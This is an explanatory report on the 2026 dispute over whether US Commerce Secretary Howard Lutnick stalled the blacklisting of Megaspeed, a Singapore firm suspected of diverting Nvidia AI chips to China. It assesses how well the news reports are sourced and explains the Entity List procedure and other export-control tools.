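# Howard Lutnick, Megaspeed and the delayed US action on suspected Nvidia chip diversion (2026)

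## What is the dispute about, and who is involved?

On 11 November 2026, the news outlet Axios reported that President Donald Trump had approved action three times that year against companies suspected of diverting Nvidia's artificial intelligence chips to China, and that his Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, had delayed it each time. The Commerce Department added Megaspeed of Singapore, the company at the centre of the dispute, to the US trade blacklist on 23 November. Lutnick is due to answer senators' questions in public on 17 December.

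The account comes from *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026), which relied on six unnamed officials and insiders. Some had heard the discussions and others had only been briefed on them. Commerce spokesperson Kristen Eichamer denied that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had confronted Lutnick, and did not immediately comment on the rest of the story. Five days later, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) issued a joint statement to correct what they called "inaccurate information" in public reporting. They described an investigation of Megaspeed going back to 2024 and credited Lutnick's department with it, but mentioned neither the blacklist nor Trump's reported approvals. The two accounts conflict less than they appear to, because Commerce could have been investigating Megaspeed while declining to blacklist it. The dispute is over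 the blacklisting, and whether Lutnick was obstructing a decision by the president or still trying to change it.

### Chips and licences

An AI chip is a processor that does a very large number of simple calculations at once. Companies install thousands of them in data centres to train AI models, which means repeatedly adjusting a model's internal numbers using large amounts of data, and then to run the finished models for users. Nvidia, a Californian company, designs the chips most in demand. A developer with fewer or weaker chips can still build models, but more slowly and at greater cost, so a government that controls the supply of chips has some control over what a rival can build.

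The official case for keeping the best chips from China appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The bureau, BIS for short, is the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls. Its argument is that models trained and run on this much computing power could support military and intelligence work, from the design of weapons to cyber-espionage and disinformation. (The text has "Super Intelligence" wherever a reader would expect "artificial intelligence", because an executive order prescribes the term.)

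Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has long argued that letting China buy less powerful chips gives it less reason to develop its own and keeps it dependent on the United States. According to Caputo and Curi, Huang has largely convinced Trump and Lutnick. His argument supports selling weaker chips openly, but it does not by itself explain why anyone would leave a suspected smuggler alone.

An export licence is the government's permission for a particular transaction. The exporter applies to BIS, stating what it wants to ship, to whom and for what use. BIS reviews the application under the policy it has set for that type of case. The outcome is open under "case-by-case" review, but an application that faces a "presumption of denial" will probably be refused. The controls still apply after the goods leave the United States. If a firm in Singapore sends American chips on to another country,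 the regulations call this a re-export, and it generally needs a licence if a direct shipment from the United States would have needed one.

A shipment may need a licence because of its destination, its intended use or its buyer. Well before November 2026, for instance, exporters needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company headquartered in China or with an ultimate parent there, even for delivery elsewhere. The Entity List, which the press calls the trade blacklist, names foreign parties to which nobody may send US-controlled goods without a licence. According to a BIS notice in the Federal Register, the End-User Review Committee generally decides who goes on the list. Commerce chairs the committee, whose other members are Defense, Energy, State and, where appropriate, the Treasury. Bonifacic (2026) explained in *Commerce Department adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist* that the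 listing bars American companies from selling technology to Megaspeed without a federal licence.

### Three routes to the same chips

News coverage tends to conflate three different ways a company in China can get access to Nvidia's chips. Caputo and Curi's headline was about curbing "chip sales to China", but their story was about companies that officials suspected of diversion. The difference matters because a person can favour one route and want to close another. Trump, for example, has agreed to some sales to China and has also approved a crackdown on diversion, according to Axios.

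In a licensed sale, the exporter gets the US government's permission before shipping to a Chinese buyer. Such sales were lawful throughout 2024 to 2026, but the government changed how much it would allow. In 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would loosen the controls on Nvidia's H200, an older but still powerful chip, and Trump agreed to allow sales in exchange for a 25% tariff.

Diversion means sending a controlled product to a buyer or country other than the one declared or permitted. In a simple case, a seller ships chips to a firm in Southeast Asia that has promised to use them there, but the firm or one of its customers sends them on to China without a licence. That was unlawful in all three years. The first shipment, however, needed little permission. Until 19 November 2026, exporters did not need a licence for advanced chips on the basis of a Singapore destination alone.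 In January 2025 the Biden administration published a worldwide licence requirement, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, but BIS never enforced it and announced in May 2025 that it would rescind it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now requires a licence for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where it sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if they meet certain reporting requirements. BIS can look for diversion through an end-use check, an inspection to confirm that exported goods are in the place and with the party the exporter named.

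With remote access, a Chinese company rents time on machines in, say, a Malaysian data centre and sends its data and programs there over the internet, so no chips travel to China. Before 19 November 2026, exporters did not need a licence solely because a Chinese company would use the chips remotely, so Chinese companies could generally use chips abroad that they could not import. The rule about headquarters and parent companies still applied, so a supplier needed a licence if the operator of the Malaysian data centre had a Chinese parent, even if the chips stayed in Malaysia.

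BIS closed much of this gap with the rule of 19 November. An exporter now needs a licence when it has "knowledge" that advanced chips will go to a data centre supplying a significant volume of computing power to a company with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country in the regulations' Country Group D:5. Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or face future export restrictions. The rule leaves out commercial recommender systems, the software online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people.

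Whether a company like Megaspeed broke export rules depends largely on facts that outsiders cannot easily see. Letting Chinese customers use chips in a data centre only over the internet may have broken no export rule before 19 November 2026. The legal position would be very different if some of the chips were missing from the data centre, or if the operator had a Chinese parent company that the seller did not know about.

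### The people

Trump makes the final decision on export controls, as Caputo and Curi note. Curi (2026), in *Trump sticks by Commerce Secretary Lutnick despite Nvidia inaction*, quoted a White House official on 12 November as saying that the president had "complete confidence" in Lutnick. Under him, the Commerce Department handles the blacklisting of companies. Lutnick heads the department, and Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary, leads BIS. Axios's sources describe both men as resisting action on Megaspeed.

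Treasury Secretary Bessent told CNBC that the Treasury and other departments agreed on listing Megaspeed but that Commerce "has the pen", according to *Senate panel authorizes Lutnick subpoena if he skips hearing* (Lotz and Pantazi, 2026). This is the critics' most useful evidence so far because it comes from a named cabinet member. It supports the claim that Commerce caused the delay, but it does not confirm that Trump gave an order.

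According to Axios, Bessent had the support of everyone else who went to the Oval Office to see Trump on 5 November. Marco Rubio is both Secretary of State and National Security Adviser. Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Inside Bessent's Situation Room confrontation with Lutnick over China chip security* that he oversaw a classified May 2026 memo that is a major part of the story. Pete Hegseth is Defense Secretary. Jamieson Greer is the US Trade Representative, the official responsible for trade negotiations. His support carries some weight because Lutnick reportedly objected that the controls would start a trade war.

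Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November after reports about his private conduct, but had returned to the post by 3 December, when he testified to the Senate Banking Committee. According to a summary of separate testimony by Senator Andy Kim, a Democrat, Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told Congress that he had direct access to shape Commerce's export rules before their release and that he shared drafts with Chinese companies.

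Alice Huang was an executive of Megaspeed. The Departments of Commerce and Justice call her its chief executive, while Axios has called her an employee. US intelligence suspects her of being a Chinese agent, according to Axios, which also reported that Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang had an affair with her. He disputes that she is a Chinese asset, according to PBS News's *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Axios's accounts mention no family relation between the two Huangs. In a joint statement, Commerce and Justice officials confirmed a criminal investigation of Megaspeed but announced no charges against the company or her. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) noted that BIS cited a significant risk of diversion when it blacklisted Megaspeed and six other firms. BIS did not allege a completed offence.

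### Timeline

The entries up to June 2025 are based on the joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments, and those from autumn 2025 to 5 November 2026 on Axios's unnamed sources.

- 2024: Commerce opens an investigation into Megaspeed for possible export control violations.
- May 2025: Commerce investigators ask Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed.
- June 2025: Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. BIS agents and Singaporean officers carry out an end-use check at the company and interview Alice Huang.
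- Autumn 2025: White House and intelligence officials begin pressing Commerce to act against Megaspeed.
- May 2026: The classified memo about Jensen Huang's relationship with Alice Huang reaches Trump and other officials. Trump approves action against suspected diversion.
- August 2026: Trump approves action again.
- 5 November 2026: Trump approves action for the third time, after meetings in the Situation Room and the Oval Office.
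- 11 November 2026: Axios publishes its account of the delays.
- 16 November 2026: Commerce and Justice issue their joint statement.
- 19 November 2026: The BIS rule on remote access takes effect.
- 23 November 2026: Commerce adds Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List.
- 2 December 2026: The Senate Banking Committee sets a sworn interview with Lutnick for 17 December, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Lutnick looks forward to ‘clearing the air’ on Nvidia on 17 December*.
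- 3 December 2026: The U.S. Department of Commerce (2026) announces that Lutnick will testify that day at a public hearing. The committee authorises its chairman, Tim Scott, to subpoena him if he fails to appear.

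## What does Axios say happened on 5 November, and how well is it supported?

Axios published its account in two articles by Marc Caputo and Maria Curi on 11 November. The first described a confrontation between Bessent and Lutnick in the White House Situation Room on 5 November. The second reported that the same officials then went to the Oval Office, and that Trump had approved action for the third time that year. Neither article cited a document from either meeting, so the account depends on what unnamed people remembered or had heard from others.

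### The Situation Room

On 5 November, two days after the midterm elections, Lutnick met Bessent, Hegseth, Greer and Rubio in the Situation Room, a secure set of conference rooms in the West Wing. Bessent asked him, "How come Megaspeed isn't on the entities list?" Curi and Caputo got that quote from a source briefed on the meeting, who may not have been there. Their sources said Lutnick stammered at first, then answered, "I don't know. I'll look into it."

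One source called the answer "bullshit", saying Lutnick had resisted action ever since he personally received the May memo outlining the problems with Megaspeed. Kessler had heard repeated warnings about the company in meetings of deputies and had replied, "That's a decision for the secretary." If both men were quoted accurately, Kessler was leaving the matter to Lutnick while Lutnick claimed not to know why nothing had happened.

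The afternoon story quotes Lutnick differently. Caputo and Curi wrote that the group sided with Bessent, and that Lutnick appeared to agree but then muttered, "I need to check with the president." He could have said both this and "I'll look into it" in the same meeting, though neither story gives the order. Both remarks could be ways of putting off a question, but the one about the president could also mean that Lutnick thought Trump's view differed from that of the others in the room.

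The others took it as stalling. According to Caputo and Curi's sources, officials had repeatedly believed that Commerce was about to impose the controls, and each time nothing happened. One official said Lutnick had previously met Trump in private to change his mind.

### The Oval Office

This time somebody in the room replied, "Great. Why don't we do it today?" At around 5pm the group went to see Trump.

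Trump called Elon Musk, whom Caputo and Curi describe as a tech adviser, and Musk sided with Rubio, Bessent, Greer and Hegseth, who were arguing for the controls. Only Lutnick objected, warning that the move "will start a trade war with China". The others answered that China was already doing what he feared. Trump then decided to go ahead, saying "Let's get it done."

Once they were outside, Lutnick told the others, "I'll develop some options and come back." One source said that everyone objected, telling him that Trump had already decided and that he should carry it out. The source added that it still hadn't happened.

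That complaint is weaker than it sounds if it concerns only the November decision. There were only three working days between the evening of 5 November and Axios's publication, because the period included a weekend and Veterans Day, a federal holiday, on 11 November. BIS puts a company on the Entity List by publishing a rule in the Federal Register, and a department could reasonably need more than three days to prepare one. Lutnick's reported offer of "options" gave his colleagues a reason to expect another delay, but by 11 November there had hardly been time for one. The charge of stalling therefore depends largely on what happened after the earlier approvals.

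### The approvals in May and August

Caputo and Curi wrote in Axios that Trump approved action "on at least three separate occasions", but they describe only the last. They say another was in August, but they do not give the day, name anyone who was present, quote Trump, or explain what he approved or how Commerce responded.

At a meeting in May, after the classified memo had circulated, Bessent, Hegseth, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton and White House officials pressed Lutnick and Kessler to act, "and they were refusing", according to one source. Caputo and Curi do not say that Trump attended, or whether he had already given his approval. If he had, Lutnick and Kessler were refusing to carry out a presidential decision; otherwise, they were arguing their side of an open question, which is a normal part of their jobs.

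The best-described approval had been waiting for less than a week when Axios published. The earlier approvals, which could show months of obstruction, are barely described, so "three times" makes the case against Lutnick sound better documented than it is. One date and a description of what Trump approved in May or August would strengthen the case more than further quotations from the Oval Office.

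### Denial and corroboration

Commerce has denied only part of this. The morning story first ran without a response from the department, but by early afternoon Curi and Caputo had added one from its spokesperson, Kristen Eichamer: "This is false. Secretary Bessent and Secretary Lutnick had no such conversation." Axios had not yet published anything about the Oval Office. When it did, Eichamer again denied the confrontation but would not immediately comment on the other allegations.

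Her words most naturally mean that the exchange never took place, but they could have a narrower meaning, for example that Bessent spoke to the whole group and the two men had no conversation of their own. Eichamer did not deny that the meeting happened or that Megaspeed came up. She also did not deny the approvals, which Commerce left out of its joint statement with the Justice Department on 16 November. Departments often refuse to discuss private conversations with a president, so the omission doesn't show that the allegation is true. Still, Commerce has flatly denied the less serious allegation, about the exchange, without addressing the more serious one, about the approvals.

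CNN also reported the confrontation, citing two people familiar with the matter. According to a summary of its report by ChinaTechNews.com (2026), *US Treasury Secy Confronts Commerce Secy Over Reluctance to Flag Nvidia Chip*, they too said that Bessent pressed Lutnick about Megaspeed in the Situation Room that Thursday, and that Lutnick did not immediately commit to any specific action. This is the best outside support for the confrontation, and it makes Eichamer's denial harder to accept in its broad sense. But CNN did not name its sources either, and they may be among the people who spoke to Axios. Two news organisations checked the story, but it may not have eight separate sources.

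In his CNBC interview on 13 November, Bessent said that "Treasury, War, USTR, and State" had wanted Megaspeed on the Entity List "for months" (Lotz, 2026, *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick*). ("War" is the Defense Department, and USTR is Greer's office.) Bessent's remark about the pen meant that Commerce does the drafting, and he told the interviewer to ask Commerce about its internal processes. Lotz noted that Bessent did not deny the reports of tension with Lutnick.

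The interview confirms an important part of the background to Axios's story. The four agencies Bessent named are those whose heads reportedly opposed Lutnick on 5 November. But his list cannot be read as a count of votes, because BIS does not name the Trade Representative as a member of the End-User Review Committee, and the Treasury does not always take part.

Catalini and Rugaber (2026) report in *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China* that Bessent was "frustrated" because, he said, Trump had "made it very clear" that China should get no Nvidia chips above the H100. Of Bessent's reported remarks, this comes closest to claiming that Commerce was going against the president, but it describes a general policy, not a decision taken on 5 November. It is also hard to reconcile with Trump's agreement to let Nvidia sell China the H200, an upgraded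 H100. Bessent may have named the wrong chip. Either way, the remark does not establish what Trump told Lutnick to do about Megaspeed.

Two other newspapers had reported resistance at Commerce. The Financial Times found that the department was delaying efforts to blacklist Megaspeed despite pressure from several agencies, as Curi and Caputo acknowledged in their morning story. That matches what Bessent later said. The New York Times reported on 12 November that Lutnick had resisted greater limits on sales of Nvidia's more advanced chips to China, according to Catalini and Rugaber. This fits Axios's account of him, but it is weaker support because a person can oppose limits on open sales and still favour action against smuggling.

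The evidence for each main claim is as follows.

| Claim | Axios's source | Support from elsewhere | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bessent challenged Lutnick about Megaspeed in the Situation Room | Unnamed; a person briefed on the meeting supplied Bessent's words | CNN's two unnamed sources | Commerce denied it |
| Other departments wanted Megaspeed on the Entity List | Unnamed officials | Bessent, by name, on CNBC; the Financial Times | Commerce did not immediately respond to Bessent's remarks |
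| Trump decided to go ahead on 5 November | Unnamed; Axios does not specify who heard him | Nothing in Bessent's reported remarks | Commerce did not immediately comment |
| Lutnick then offered to "develop some options" | Unnamed; one source described the others' reaction | Nothing in Bessent's reported remarks | Commerce did not immediately comment |
| Trump approved action in May and August | Unnamed, with almost no detail | Nothing in Bessent's reported remarks | Commerce did not immediately comment |
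| Lutnick had met Trump privately to change his mind | One unnamed official | Nothing in Bessent's reported remarks | Commerce did not immediately comment |

Curi and Caputo also looked through the Federal Register and found that Commerce had not added any companies to the Entity List in more than a year. Anyone can check this without relying on a witness, and it supports the charge of inaction. It also makes Megaspeed look less like a special case. If Commerce was listing nobody, the delay may have come from a general policy towards China, which Trump could have known about and accepted.

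Much of the other coverage added no evidence about the meetings. Reuters' *Lutnick stalled Trump crackdown on diversion of Nvidia chips to China* (2026) attributed its whole account of them to Axios, adding only that the White House and Lutnick's spokesperson had not immediately responded to a request for comment. Novak's *Howard Lutnick Doesn't Want to Stop the Flow of Nvidia Chips Overseas* (2026), published on Gizmodo about an hour after Caputo and Curi's report, credited Axios for the news that Trump had given the go-ahead and Lutnick was stalling. Its headline goes further than Caputo and Curi's reporting, in which Lutnick resists measures against suspected diversion to China, not controls on all overseas sales.

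Many headlines about Bessent's interview were also based on a single statement. Rogelberg (2026), in *Scott Bessent says Treasury wanted to blacklist Megaspeed 'for months'*, summarised him as saying that only Commerce had the power to restrict the company. His phrase "has the pen" is a weaker claim, because the department that drafts a decision can delay it without having the sole right to make it.

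### What did Trump approve?

Caputo and Curi describe what the approvals covered in several ways. They write that Trump authorised a crackdown on "companies suspected of diverting" Nvidia's chips, and that Bessent wanted "the export controls, particularly on Megaspeed". They also refer to an "export limit" and to action against "suspected diversions". Trump might have agreed to put Megaspeed on the Entity List, to list a group of companies, or to bring in new licensing rules for a whole region. He might also have agreed only that something had to be done and left the choice to others.

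The meaning of Lutnick's offer to come back with options depends on what Trump had approved. If Trump had approved listing Megaspeed, there were no options left to develop, and Lutnick was trying to reopen the decision. If Trump had approved only a general crackdown, someone still had to choose specific measures, and Commerce was the obvious department to do it. The source who described the scene clearly took the first view, saying the others thought the decision only had to be carried out. Lutnick's own version is not public.

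His warning about a trade war doesn't show whether the matter was limited to Megaspeed, one company in Singapore, or was something bigger. According to Curi and Caputo, he had spent the past year undoing efforts to hold Megaspeed to account because he feared that this alone would escalate the trade war.

Later events don't settle the question either. The BIS rule of 19 November and the blacklisting four days later may have been the package Trump had approved on 5 November or, equally, a response to the scandal, which had become public in the meantime.

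Caputo and Curi mention no signature, order or memorandum. "Let's get it done" is a spoken instruction. A cabinet secretary should still follow it, but it does not by itself put a company on the Entity List, and it leaves no text to consult if people disagree about what it covered. If an aide wrote the decision down that evening, the note would be better evidence than any of the quotations. An account from Musk would also be better evidence, because he heard at least part of the discussion and does not run any of the departments in dispute.

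The biggest gap is what happened between Trump's approvals, since he would not normally need to approve the same thing three times. Commerce may have ignored him after May and again after August, as the word "stalled" implies, or Trump may have changed his mind. The official who said that Lutnick had met the president privately did not say whether Lutnick had persuaded him. If he had, Lutnick went over the heads of colleagues who believed the matter was settled, and they later persuaded Trump to change his mind back. Lutnick would then not have been defying Trump in the months between, and it would have been sensible for him to say "I need to check with the president."

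Trump's public behaviour gives this reading some support. The White House official who said on 12 November that Trump had confidence in Lutnick also praised his record on trade and tariffs. In her report on the statement, Curi described the delay as "a view within the administration", although she also repeated that Lutnick had failed to act despite pressure from the president himself. Eight days later Trump himself said that he had not lost confidence in Lutnick, according to Europa Press' *El secretario de Comercio de EEUU conserva la confianza de Donald Trump* (2026). One would not expect a president to talk this way about someone who had disobeyed him three times. Still, presidents often stand by embattled cabinet members for political reasons, and admitting that Lutnick had ignored him would have made Trump look weak. In its statement, the White House neither confirmed nor denied the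 approvals.

### Why the sources might have talked

The unnamed people quoted in the two Axios stories are all critical of Lutnick or his department. Caputo and Curi call their six sources "high-level" but do not say which agencies they work for. Four of the five cabinet-level officials in the Situation Room wanted the same outcome, so six people from their staffs could easily agree and still give only one side's version. Those who had only been briefed may have heard that version from the same colleague.

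Bessent and Lutnick both wanted to be Treasury Secretary during Trump's transition, Curi and Caputo noted, and they clashed over trade policy after Trump chose Bessent. The reporters added this background when they updated their story, along with Commerce's denial. Nothing shows that Bessent or his staff were among the sources, and Treasury's spokespeople could not immediately be reached. But in the morning story Bessent asks the blunt question and Lutnick stammers, which is probably how an ally of Bessent's would tell it.

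Officials from the other departments also had a reason to talk. The May memo had gone to Trump and several of them, and by November members of Congress were asking what the administration had done about it. In Axios's account, Trump approved action each time and nearly everyone around him pushed for it, which leaves only Commerce to blame. That version helped almost everyone who had known about Megaspeed and might have to explain why the company could still buy American chips.

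Some of Axios's sources may also have wanted Lutnick to lose his job. On 12 November, the day after the Axios stories, two people familiar with the situation told Reuters that senior White House officials were discussing whether to push him out (Renshaw, Landay and Shepardson, 2026, *White House weighs Lutnick's ouster after Nvidia scandal*). It is just as possible that the stories and the anger in Congress started those discussions. Other sources may have cared mainly about the policy and hoped that publicity would force Commerce to act. Commerce did blacklist Megaspeed twelve days later.

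These motives are a good reason to distrust details like the stammer, the muttering and the suggestion that somebody "called his bluff", which a hostile witness can shade without much risk. Inventing a decision by Trump would have been far riskier, because Trump or Musk could have contradicted it the same day. Trump therefore probably did say something on 5 November that most of the people present took as approval. This argument is weaker for the approvals Axios describes in May and August, because it gives so little detail that a vague expression of support from Trump could have become an "approval" in the retelling.

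## How does a company get on the Entity List, and who can hold that up?

A committee of US agencies can put a foreign company on the Entity List by majority vote, even if the Commerce Department objects. But Commerce chairs the committee and controls the steps immediately before and after the vote, so it could have been outvoted on Megaspeed and still delayed the listing.

Part 744 of the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS administers, sets out the procedure. Section 744.11 covers the grounds for listing, section 744.16 covers the effects, and Supplement No. 5 covers the committee. BIS last amended the supplement in September 2024. CustomsMobile's online copy from August 2026, *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, has the same text, so the procedure had not changed by the time of Trump's second reported approval.

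### The grounds for listing

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 744.11 License requirements that apply to entities* allows the government to list a company if there is "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that it has been involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. Officials must be able to point to particular facts but do not have to prove a violation, so Commerce did not need to wait for the Justice Department to finish its criminal investigation of Megaspeed.

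The section gives five examples of conduct that can justify a listing, including support for terrorism and obstruction of an end-use check. The broadest is conduct that poses a risk of violating the export rules, where the committee believes that reviewing shipments in advance would help BIS prevent violations. This example best fits suspected chip diversion. BIS cannot use the section to list an American company such as Nvidia.

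The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can add a company to the Entity List based on either information that it diverts goods or a significant risk of diversion. In *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), the last round before Megaspeed's, BIS cited information that seven Turkish companies "divert U.S.-origin items to Iran". For Megaspeed, it cited only a significant risk.

### From proposal to publication

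Any agency on the committee can propose adding a company, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*. The chair circulates the proposal, and members must vote within 30 days of first receiving it unless they all agree to postpone. Adding a company takes a majority vote, but removing one or changing its entry takes a unanimous vote. A single agency could therefore block Megaspeed's removal once it was on the list, unless a higher body overruled that agency.

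An agency that dislikes the result can appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, then to the Export Administration Review Board, and finally to the president. If a body fails to reach a majority by its deadline, the matter automatically moves up a level. Executive Order 12981, *Administration of Export Controls* (Federal Register, 1995), gives the Advisory Committee and the Review Board 11 days each to decide, and gives a dissenting agency five days to appeal. A contested proposal could get from the End-User Review Committee to the president in about ten weeks. If the committee's chair had circulated one on Megaspeed in mid-May, it could have formally reached Trump by late July.

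Commerce also has a special role in appeals. The committee's chair acts as secretary to both higher bodies in these cases, and the Commerce Secretary chairs the Review Board, whose members include the Secretaries of State and Defense, according to an older executive order reproduced by Justia. Lutnick would have presided over an appeal about his own department's position, but he could have been outvoted.

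After a final decision, the chair informs BIS, which drafts the change to the list and publishes it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The other agencies do not review the draft again, and BIS does not have to ask for public comments first. One set of additions took effect on 8 October 2025, the day before they were published.

BIS's docket numbers appear to begin with a date, which would give a rough idea of how long the paperwork takes. If so, BIS put the October 2025 additions into effect nine days after numbering them, and filed another rule on 5 November 2026, also nine days after numbering it. Officials would have done some of the work before numbering the rules, but the paperwork alone would not explain a wait of several months for Megaspeed.

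### Was there a majority for listing Megaspeed?

According to Bot Mutiny, BIS stated in its 23 November rule that the committee had decided to add Megaspeed. Neither the date of that decision nor any record of a vote is public.

Bessent said on CNBC that the four departments "were in favor of" listing the company, according to the wording that the journalist Aaron Rupar (2026) posted. This could mean that they had voted for the listing, had formally proposed it, or had only told Commerce what they wanted.

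Of those four, only State and Defense always have a vote. Greer, the Trade Representative, has no vote but could apply political pressure. The regulations do not specify who decides when the Treasury takes part. Bessent did not mention Energy, which has a permanent seat and whose position is not public.

The possible results are easy to work out if Commerce voted against, State and Defense voted in favour, and each member had one vote. (The regulations don't spell out the one-vote rule, but a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives (2024) would have put it into law.)

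| Members taking part | Energy in favour | Energy against |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce, State, Defense and Energy | 3–1: Megaspeed goes on the list | 2–2: no majority, so the matter goes to the Advisory Committee |
| The same four, plus the Treasury in favour | 4–1: Megaspeed goes on the list | 3–2: Megaspeed goes on the list |

If the Treasury took part, there was a majority however Energy voted. Without the Treasury, a majority would have depended on Energy. If Energy had sided with Commerce, the resulting tie would not have defeated the proposal, which would have moved up towards the president. If Energy had abstained, the vote would have been 2–1, and the regulations do not make clear whether that counts as a majority.

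Commerce's opposition alone therefore can't explain months of delay if a proposal was already before the committee. Perhaps no agency submitted one, or the chair did not circulate it. The members might also have agreed to postpone the vote, or BIS might not have published a decision they had made.

### Where Commerce could delay

The chair has to circulate proposals but has no deadline for doing so, and could hold up the whole procedure by not circulating one. The 30 days start only when the members receive the proposal. An agency dissatisfied with "the outcome of the vote" can appeal, but the supplement gives it no clear way to do so when no vote has taken place.

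Commerce can also delay a listing at the end of the process, because BIS drafts the change and the supplement sets no deadline for doing so. Bessent's remark that Commerce "has the pen" is literally true of this step. In between, the department has less power. It cannot postpone a vote on its own, and although it can appeal if it loses, an appeal should take weeks rather than months.

The procedure also complicates the criticism of Lutnick, because State or Defense could have submitted a proposal at any time. Curi and Caputo describe officials pressing Lutnick and warning Kessler in meetings, but they do not mention a formal proposal. If a department submitted one and Commerce never circulated it, a dated document should exist that proves the delay. If no department submitted one, the other departments complained about Commerce for months without taking the one step that could have forced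 a vote.

### What a president's approval can do

Trump's reported words on 5 November did not change what anyone could legally sell to Megaspeed. Exporters have to follow published rules and any individual notices from BIS, and a conversation in the Oval Office does not bind them.

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the president the power to control exports, and the Commerce Secretary exercises it on his behalf. If a dispute over a listing is appealed to the president, his decision is final, and his approval clears the change for publication. No one has reported that the Megaspeed dispute reached Trump this way.

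He could probably have decided it anyway, because the underlying power is his. Under section 744.16, in the version on the website of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the committee only "generally" makes the decisions, which leaves some room for this. But "Let's get it done" would not have been enough to list the companies, because BIS would still have had to publish a rule with their names and licence terms, and officials would have needed facts that met the standard for listing.

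If a secretary does not act, the president can send him a signed order with a deadline or give the instruction to someone else in the department, such as Kessler. The president can also dismiss the secretary without giving a reason or getting a vote in Congress.

Another option is to have a different department do the drafting, as the administration did in November with the rule on remote access. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. That is an odd detail for a press release, and Commerce may have wanted to distance itself from the result. The announcement came ten days after the Oval Office meeting. By mid-November, at least, the White House could clearly get a rule through BIS without leaving the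 drafting to Lutnick's staff.

### What a listing restricts

The licence requirement applies whether the listed company is the buyer, an intermediary, the recipient or the final user. It can cover everything "subject to" US export rules, including US-made goods anywhere in the world and some foreign products that depend on US technology. A Malaysian distributor of Nvidia servers therefore has to comply, as Nvidia does.

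Each entry on the list specifies which goods need a licence and how the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will treat applications. Exporters can rarely use licence exceptions, which are standing permissions to ship some goods without applying. BIS usually applies a presumption of denial, although it notes that exporters "can always apply for a license". Megaspeed's entry covers all items subject to the rules, so it includes ordinary network equipment and controlled software as well as AI chips.

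A listed company keeps the chips it already has, and it can go on using them or renting them to customers if no other rule forbids it. The listing doesn't by itself stop it from selling those chips, because the licence requirement applies only when the listed company receives the goods. Sending advanced chips on to China would still require a licence under other rules. The company can also buy products that fall outside American export rules. A listing does not freeze its bank accounts or convict it of anything.

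Some shipments may also arrive after a company is listed. In October 2025, BIS let goods already on their way on 8 October continue under the old rules if they arrived by 7 November.

### The affiliates rule

Normally, a listing covers only the companies it names, so a listed company can get around it by having a subsidiary buy the goods. In September 2025, BIS tried to prevent this with the affiliates rule, which extended the restrictions to foreign companies at least 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by listed firms.

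Under the wording in eCFR's *Part 744*, separate holdings add up, so the rule would cover a business owned 30% by one listed company and 20% by another. It would also apply down a chain of companies, so if a listed firm owned half of a second company, which owned half of a third, the restrictions would cover all three. An exporter who could not establish who owned a customer had to resolve the doubt or apply for a licence.

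Koren and Spicher (2026), in *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008*, estimated that the rule added controls on 20,000 companies in China alone. Their analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes how China retaliated and the administration suspended the rule after Trump and Xi Jinping met in Busan in October 2025. The suspension began on 10 November 2025 and was to last until 9 November 2026 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

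BIS has since extended the suspension, and its Federal Register notice, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), confirms the reported new date of 10 January 2027. Kessler signed the notice, and BIS filed it at 4:15pm on 5 November. By Axios's account, Bessent, Lutnick and the others went to see Trump about Megaspeed less than an hour later. Commerce was therefore formally continuing one of the concessions in the trade truce on the day Trump reportedly approved a crackdown, though the timing may well be a coincidence because the old suspension was about to expire.

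While the rule is suspended, BIS has to name every subsidiary it wants to restrict. It did so on 23 November by listing Megaspeed companies under Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. If the suspension ends in January, the restrictions will also cover any other foreign company in which Megaspeed's listed companies hold at least a 50% stake.

### Faster tools

BIS could have restricted sales to Megaspeed without publishing a listing. Under section 744.11, it can tell an individual exporter that specified goods for a particular customer now need a licence. Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. Officials can give the notice orally if they follow up in writing within two working days. The legal standard is the same as for a listing, but only the exporter that receives the notice has to comply.

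A letter to Nvidia would have added little after June 2025, when Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. BIS would also have needed to write to server makers and distributors that could supply the same chips. BIS doesn't routinely publish such letters, so Megaspeed's absence from the Entity List does not prove that BIS took no other action.

A temporary denial order is stronger than an Entity List designation and can bar a company from dealing in US-controlled goods altogether, including as a seller. Under section 766.24 of the regulations, the Assistant Secretary for Export Enforcement can issue one for up to 180 days without first hearing from the company, and can renew it. BIS must show that the order is necessary to prevent an imminent violation, which can mean one that is either about to happen or likely. Old evidence of diversion might justify an Entity List designation but not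 a denial order, unless it also pointed to another violation.

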